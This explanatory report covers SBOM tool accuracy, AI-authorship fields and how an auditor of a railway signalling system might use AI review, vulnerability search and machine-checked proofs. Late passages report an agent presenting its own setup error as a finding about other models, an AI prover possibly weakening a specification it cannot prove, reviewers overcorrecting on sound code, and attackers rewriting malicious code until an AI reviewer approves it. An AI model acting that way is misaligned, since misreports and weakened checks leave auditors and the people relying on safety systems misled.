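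Bhuiyan and colleagues generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular GitHub repositories in ten languages, using GitHub's built-in tool, Microsoft's SBOM Tool, Trivy and Syft. They worked out the actual dependencies of 600 repositories for comparison. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average share of actual components that the tool found, and the second is the share of its entries that were correct.

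| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57% / 34% | 38% / 47% | 87% / 88% |
| Microsoft | 66% / 44% | 98% / 79% | 80% / 88% |
| Trivy | 32% / 20% | 55% / 56% | 27% / 65% |
| Syft | 34% / 13% | 37% / 56% | 40% / 64% |

At these rates, if the hospital's product used 200 Python packages, the best tool would find about 133, miss about 67, and list about 167 entries that don't belong. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't on the list, but that conclusion would be unsafe with a third of the components missing.

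The figures probably understate some tools' accuracy. For Python, the researchers installed each project and recorded which packages were installed, so a tool that also listed testing packages would score lower for reporting real dependencies. GitHub's tool has an advantage in JavaScript because it can read the same lock files that the researchers used to check the results. A company may also get a more accurate SBOM by generating it during the build, when it can see exactly what it is packaging, than by using a tool that scans source code.

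Much of the disagreement between tools comes from differences in which packages they include. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the output of three tools with the lock files of 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. In JavaScript, cdxgen found 98.7% of the packages, Syft 43.8% and Trivy 32.7%. Syft and Trivy scored low largely because they leave out packages that only developers need, although neither does so consistently. In Rust, cdxgen found 99.3%, Syft 100% and Trivy 83.9%.

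Prado and colleagues argue that a list of development packages and a list of what runs in the finished product are both useful. A hospital looking for a flaw in its server needs the list of what runs. But Wardclock's testing tool, which could tamper with a build, would appear only in the list of development packages.

Missing lock files cause bigger gaps. Without one, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, while cdxgen's coverage of Rust packages fell to 3.2%. If a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's tool lists that package but omits everything it depends on. Only 29.9% of the Python projects had a version for every direct dependency. A scheduler's SBOM could therefore accidentally omit Wardclock if the scheduler listed its message reader without a version.

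Two tools can also give the same package different names. One project installed a modified version of the react-dom package under the original's name. Syft reported the modified package's real name, while the other two tools reported the original name. A search for either name would miss the package in some of the SBOMs.

SBOM tools do even worse on supplier names. GitHub's tool named no suppliers in any of the 10,000 SBOMs, so none of them met the full 2021 minimum. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested left the field empty too. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it evaluated was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licenses.

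*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, a 2025 literature review, describes several earlier studies in which SBOM tools missed components or gave different results. TechInformed, a technology news site, cites a 2023 study in which six tools could produce different lists for the same Java project. CISA's minimum elements do not include checks of accuracy or completeness, and a signed SBOM can still be wrong.

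### Code that never was a package

SBOM tools usually start from a project's manifest, where developers declare dependencies, or from its lock file. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) warned that relying on these files makes SBOMs inaccurate when developers put a dependency directly into their own code.

The message reader's developers asked an agent for forty lines of code to replace Wardclock. When the agent removes Wardclock from the manifest, the next SBOM no longer lists it. The forty lines have no registry name, version or purl, so they become part of the message reader's own entry. The same happens when a person copies the code by hand.

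Some tools try to find copied code. Cdxgen, for example, looks for file names that contain a library's name and version, such as jquery-3.2.1.js. It gives these guesses a confidence of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lock file. Some of the guesses are nonsense, such as a component called "for" with the version "license". The method is unlikely to find generated code, because an agent has no reason to name a file after another package and its version.

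A better suggestion appears in a CISA footnote, which describes copied code as effectively a dependency and lets the SBOM's author list it as if it were a fork, a separately maintained copy of the original. The G7 guidance also has a relationship for software "largely derived" from something else. With either approach, the message reader's developers could link the forty lines to Wardclock 2.4.1, but they would have to remember where the lines came from and add the link by hand. Code that an agent wrote from scratch and that replaced nothing would have no original to name.

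### Should an SBOM say whether AI wrote a component?

An AI-authorship field would be useful mainly because an SBOM can reach people who never look at a package's repository. A hospital trying to find code written by a faulty model could search one file instead of examining the history of 200 projects. Regulators could also use the field to see how much AI-assisted code critical systems contain. The 2026 list already added ten fields, so one more might seem like a small addition.

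It is hard to decide what an AI-authorship field should contain. Wardclock would get a "yes" for eleven lines, and so would a package that an agent wrote entirely. If a product's 200 packages had declared AI commits as often as the most-depended-on packages do (19.4%), about 39 would get a "yes". The other 161 would include both human-written packages and ones whose developers hadn't disclosed AI use. A percentage would look more informative, but someone would have to decide whether to count lines or commits, and it would still depend on disclosure.

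Companies would also have to keep the answers current. For a product with 1,200 package releases a year, spending ten minutes on each would take 200 hours, and many of the answers would be "unknown". Automatic collection would take less work where good records exist, but tools that can't identify a package's supplier are unlikely to identify reliably who or what wrote its code. Vendors would probably send the question to maintainers instead, adding to the workload of people like Tomas.

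Buyers would also learn little about risk from the answer. At the rates Xia and Miller found, bug fixes within 180 days would change 0.44 of Wardclock's eleven lines if an agent wrote them and 0.30 if a person did. The higher rate of serious security alerts in AI-written files is a better reason for concern, but scanning the code would find those alerts whoever wrote it. If buyers avoided packages marked "yes", disclosure would fall and the field would become even less accurate.

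A compulsory field is therefore probably a bad idea for now. An optional commit hash in the identifiers field would take less work, and for packages with build provenance a tool could copy it from the build record. Anyone investigating a fault could then use the hash to look for a detailed authorship record, and the SBOM would contain no claim that its author couldn't check.

Listing code that replaced a package would be more urgent, whether a person or an agent wrote the code, because someone searching for a flaw in the original package would otherwise miss the copy.

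## What would an auditor of a critical system need, and can AI do part of the work?

An auditor needs to know which parts of a system can cause harm, what those parts are supposed to do, and whether the installed program was built from the source code under review. Good records can shorten the reading from years to months, but someone still has to read the code that can hurt people. AI can do much of the searching for faults. In one test, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the known faults, and AI does better at the narrower task of finding security flaws. People still have to confirm what AI finds and decide whether the system's requirements are right.

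### Deciding what to read

In this invented audit, Petra must examine the system that controls the signals and points (the movable sections of track) on a regional railway. The system and its 300 dependencies contain two million lines of code. At 300 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading it all would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four person-years. The vendor would release several new versions in that time. Petra would also miss faults, just as participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment overlooked a third of those in a single short method.

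She therefore starts by asking how each component can affect a train. The design documents show which code can set a signal, and the SBOM shows which packages that code uses. She then ranks those packages by their records.

| Part of the system | Lines | What Petra does | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's code that can set a signal or move points, and the barrier between it and the rest | 60,000 | Reads all of it | 200 |
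| Packages in the safety part with missing build or review records | 90,000 | Reads all of it and has the vendor build it from that source | 300 |
| Packages in the safety part with good records | 250,000 | Reads a tenth, mostly recent changes | 83 |
| Everything else, such as displays and logs | 1,600,000 | Reads 1% and tests the barrier | 53 |

The total is about 640 hours, or between four and five months. Most of the saving comes from the barrier, because reading the last group alone in full would take over 5,300 hours. Good records save another 750 hours on the third group, and without them the audit would take more than twice as long.

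With a build record, Petra can judge an installed package by its source. A record of independent review is a reason to read less of a change, but never a reason to skip it. Authorship records are the weakest guide because many are missing, but she might move a package up the list if an agent wrote most of it and only the person who ran the agent reviewed it.

A package's rank also depends on where it runs. Wardclock belongs in the last group if the railway uses it only to read the timestamps in its event log, but in the hospital's medication scheduler it would be in the safety part.

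This ranking works better for accidents than for attacks. A working barrier stops a mistake in the display code from affecting the signals, but a malicious package can tamper with the safety code during the build, before any barrier exists, so Petra would have to audit the build separately. Attackers can also hide code where an auditor is least likely to look, as Jia Tan did in xz's test data.

### The limits of sampling

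Suppose the dependencies have had 10,000 changes since the last audit. If a fraction p of them are faulty, a random sample of n changes has a probability of about (1 − p)^n of missing every faulty one. If p is 1%, a sample of 299 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one that is faulty. In general, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/p changes.

If Petra finds nothing wrong in 299 changes, she can be 95% confident that under 1% of the changes are faulty. But 1% of 10,000 changes is still 100 faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that she recognizes every fault she sees. If she recognizes only two-thirds of them, her chance of finding at least one when 1% of the changes are faulty drops from 95% to 87%, and she needs about 450 changes to get back to 95%. The sample also has to be random, so the vendor can't choose it.

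A single malicious change is much harder to find this way. The chance that it is among the 299 is about 3% (299/10,000), and Petra would have to read 9,500 changes to raise that chance to 95%. Records help more than a larger sample does. If they show that only 500 of the changes affected the safety part, she can read all 500 in 250 hours at half an hour each.

### Tracing code to a requirement

Petra can read the code to learn what it does, but she also has to establish why it is there. Safety standards address this with traceability, a documented link from each requirement through the design to the code and its tests. For example, the railway might require a signal to stay red if the system loses contact with the train ahead. Petra should be able to trace that requirement to the function that implements it and to a test that cuts the connection. She should also be able to trace any line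 of the function back to the requirement.

In aviation, DO-178C grades software by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. For the three most serious of its five levels, source code has to trace to detailed requirements, and developers have to justify or remove any that doesn't. At the strictest level, someone other than the developer has to do much of the checking, and the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rail standard EN 50716 also calls for tracing from requirements through design to tests.

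The medical-device standard IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to link requirements to tests and to the measures that control each risk. It classifies ready-made components, and older code without adequate development records, as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The manufacturer must state what it needs such a component to do and, for higher-risk software, check published lists of the component's known faults. Most open-source packages would fall into this category whether people or agents wrote them.

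Tracing would have helped with the Wardclock fix. The agent also changed a function that handles missing time zones, and Ines would have had to name the requirement behind that change. Tracing would have helped less with the 1:30 mistake, because the faulty code meets a traceable requirement that "the program must not crash on ambiguous times".

DO-178C dates from 2011 and has no separate rules for code from a language model. But if developers use a tool to skip or reduce a required step and don't check its output, the standard requires them to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable. An AI that writes code doesn't need to be qualified if people carry out all the usual checks on the code. An AI that replaces one of those checks probably does, and qualifying a model whose answers vary from run to run would be difficult.

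Regulators' recent guidance deals more with AI inside products than with AI used to write code. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, for example, covers medical devices with AI functions, but not ordinary device code that an AI helped to write. Manufacturers still have to meet the existing software standards for such code.

AI can draft the links between requirements and code, which is tedious work on a large system. Someone has to check them, because a plausible link can be wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically tend to overcorrect when assessing whether code meets its requirements. A model that flags sound code as faulty wastes Petra's time, and a vendor that acts on these false alarms could introduce new faults.

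### What AI code review finds

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test of AI reviewers, uses 584 known defects traced to the pull requests they came from. AI systems reviewed those pull requests with the full repository available. The strongest systems detected about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%.

A third is better than it sounds, because these faults had presumably got past the projects' own reviewers, so AI could have caught roughly a third of what they missed. The figure depends heavily on the test. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) measured a detection rate of 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, although only 58% of its reports were correct.

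*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository. OpenCode and Claude raised only 3% to 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. In one case, a file referred to a directory that didn't exist, but OpenCode praised the file for describing the folders correctly. An auditor has good reason to read these files personally, since one bad instruction can affect everything an agent writes afterwards.

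False alarms are hard to count because a patch that is supposed to be correct may still have a defect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches, some of which were plausible but wrong. The models rejected 27 patches that were supposed to be correct, but for 24 of them they described a real defect. In 18 of the 24, the project's official fix had the same defect. Petra would want to know about such defects, even though a benchmark counts the reports as errors.

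Model size also made a difference. Opus reported missing functionality nine times, Sonnet ten times, and Haiku once. Running Opus at medium instead of high effort cut the cost of a review by less than 30%, so lowering the effort of the largest model saves little money.

Suppose 100 of Petra's 10,000 changes are faulty. An AI reviewer reads all 10,000, finds 33 of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes (an illustrative rate). Petra then has 528 flagged changes to check. At half an hour each, this takes 264 hours, or eight hours per fault if she confirms all 33. Checking her random sample of 299 would take 150 hours and find about two faults, or 75 hours per fault. On these assumptions, AI screening is the better use of her time unless it wrongly flags about half or more of the sound changes.

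At a dollar per review, also an illustrative figure, the AI would cost $10,000. Petra's 264 hours would probably cost more. The other 67 faults would still be in the system, so she can't treat an unflagged change as safe.

By the same calculation, the AI is also more likely to find a single malicious change. If it reads everything and detects a third of such changes, it has a 33% chance of finding this one, compared with about 2% for Petra if she reads only her sample and recognizes two-thirds of them. But an attacker can run the same AI reviewer on the malicious code beforehand and keep rewriting it until the reviewer approves. The AI's chance of finding the change could then be close to zero.

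### MDASH and the search for vulnerabilities

AI is better suited to searching for security flaws than to general review, because it can often prove a flaw is real by triggering it. Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, uses more than 100 specialized agents running on several models. Some look for flaws, some argue about whether the findings are right, and some try to build a working attack.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. MDASH also found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and 100% in another, and scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 real vulnerabilities. These are Microsoft's figures for its own product. With only 21 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be as low as 87%, at 95% confidence. The two Windows results cover only confirmed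 flaws, so they don't measure how many remain undiscovered.

The pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe gives a better idea of the human work involved. Its 99 checked reports came from thousands of raw findings, so at most about one finding in twenty led to a report. A Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the filtering. A Microsoft model scanned six projects, including the image tool ImageMagick and the networking package Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project.

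That comes to between one and seven hours of checking per report, depending on how many of the seven worked on a project at once. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report.

Suppose 40 of Petra's 300 packages are in the safety part and each produces as many reports as the pilot projects did. The team would need 80 working days to check the findings. The maintainers would receive 660 reports and need 330 to 660 hours to understand them before fixing anything. Many of her packages are probably much smaller than the six pilot projects, so the real numbers could be far lower. Even so, an audit that sends this work to volunteers without paying them or supplying fixes may find many flaws and get few of them repaired.

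An auditor also needs to repeat the search as new vulnerabilities are reported. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 new vulnerability records for 2026 up to 29 October, which is nearly 300 a day and more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. If Petra finished her audit in April, she could have a list of newly discovered flaws in the same code by June.

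Like a vulnerability database, such a search can miss faults that aren't security flaws. If a signal turns green because the code implements a track diagram incorrectly, MDASH has no basis for reporting the fault unless someone has specified what the signal should have done.

### Moving the audit to the specification

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, which neither tests nor reviewers can do. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it or how. This makes writing proofs an unusually good job for AI, because the checker rejects a wrong proof, which wastes only computing time.

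It does matter who wrote the specification, and whether it says what people need. A specification for Wardclock's time function could include these rules:

```
1. For every timestamp, the function returns a result without crashing.
2. Any time it returns would show that timestamp on a local clock.
3. If two times would show the same timestamp, it returns both.
```

The faulty fix satisfies the first two rules because it always chooses the first 1:30 of the night, and a clock does show 1:30 at that moment. An AI could prove that the fix satisfies both rules, and the checker would accept the proof, but the dose would still be an hour early. Only the third rule excludes the mistake, and someone has to think of that rule. Once it is written down, a nurse or a signaling engineer can understand it without reading any code.

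Petra would therefore read the specification instead of the code it covers, and ask people who know the railway what the specification leaves out. She would also check the proof's assumptions, such as that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. If an AI had written the proof, she would compare the statement it proved with the one she approved, since an AI that can't prove a rule might weaken it.

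The specification isn't always short. In 2009, developers proved that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched a specification of about 4,900 lines. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the time spent building general tools. At that rate, proving two million lines would take over 2,500 person-years, and still about 25 if AI removed 99% of the effort.

For the 60,000 lines that can set a signal, a 99% saving would leave about nine months of work, which a railway might consider worthwhile. AI can now write long machine-checked proofs, so large savings are plausible, but the 99% figure is an assumption. The time engineers spend agreeing on what the signals should do will probably fall much less.

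### When similar models write and review

Suppose an AI reviewer and a second reviewer each catch 33 of 100 faults. The second will catch about 22 of the 67 faults the first missed if their misses are independent, but none if they have exactly the same blind spots. An auditor who uses AI to check AI-written code needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and the evidence suggests something in between.

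*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a reviewer from another company catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Part of the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A small, cheap outside model didn't help. Only a third of the material was code, and the models were older than today's.

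Models from different companies still share many mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

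Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports something similar in tasks that involve following company policies. When models from two companies failed the same task, they shared an error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, and following policies is a different skill from reviewing code.

In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). People who find the same bugs with the same tools may well miss the same ones too.

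AI reviewers may also judge AI work too leniently. In early studies, models seemed to favor their own output over other models' output. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own work because that work is better.

Much of a model's preference for its own code seems to be about style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Claude's extra preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers gave all the code the same style. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference among models for their own writing, only a taste they share.

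If the bias comes from a taste that different companies' models share, Petra can't remove it by switching to another company's model. Putting all the code into a uniform style before the review takes little effort and might help. She should also hide from the reviewer who or what wrote each change.

Under DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the developer does it, and a tool may do an equivalent job. The standard was written for human developers, so it doesn't settle whether two sessions of the same model count as independent. Song's results suggest that an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent.

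AI agents can also misread their own tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial task for the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. If an agent made a similar setup mistake when testing the railway's signals, Petra could receive a confident report about a fault that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. She would need to check how the agent ran its tests as well as what it concluded. Newer models probably need the same checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

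The best protection is to measure the AI reviewer on the system it is reviewing. Petra could ask signaling engineers to plant faults in a copy of the code, including some that depend on knowing the railway, and count how many the AI finds. If they plant 59 faults and the AI finds them all, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like those. If it finds only 20, she knows roughly how much people still need to read. The engineers should invent the faults themselves, because an AI might plant only the kinds that AI reviewers can already find.
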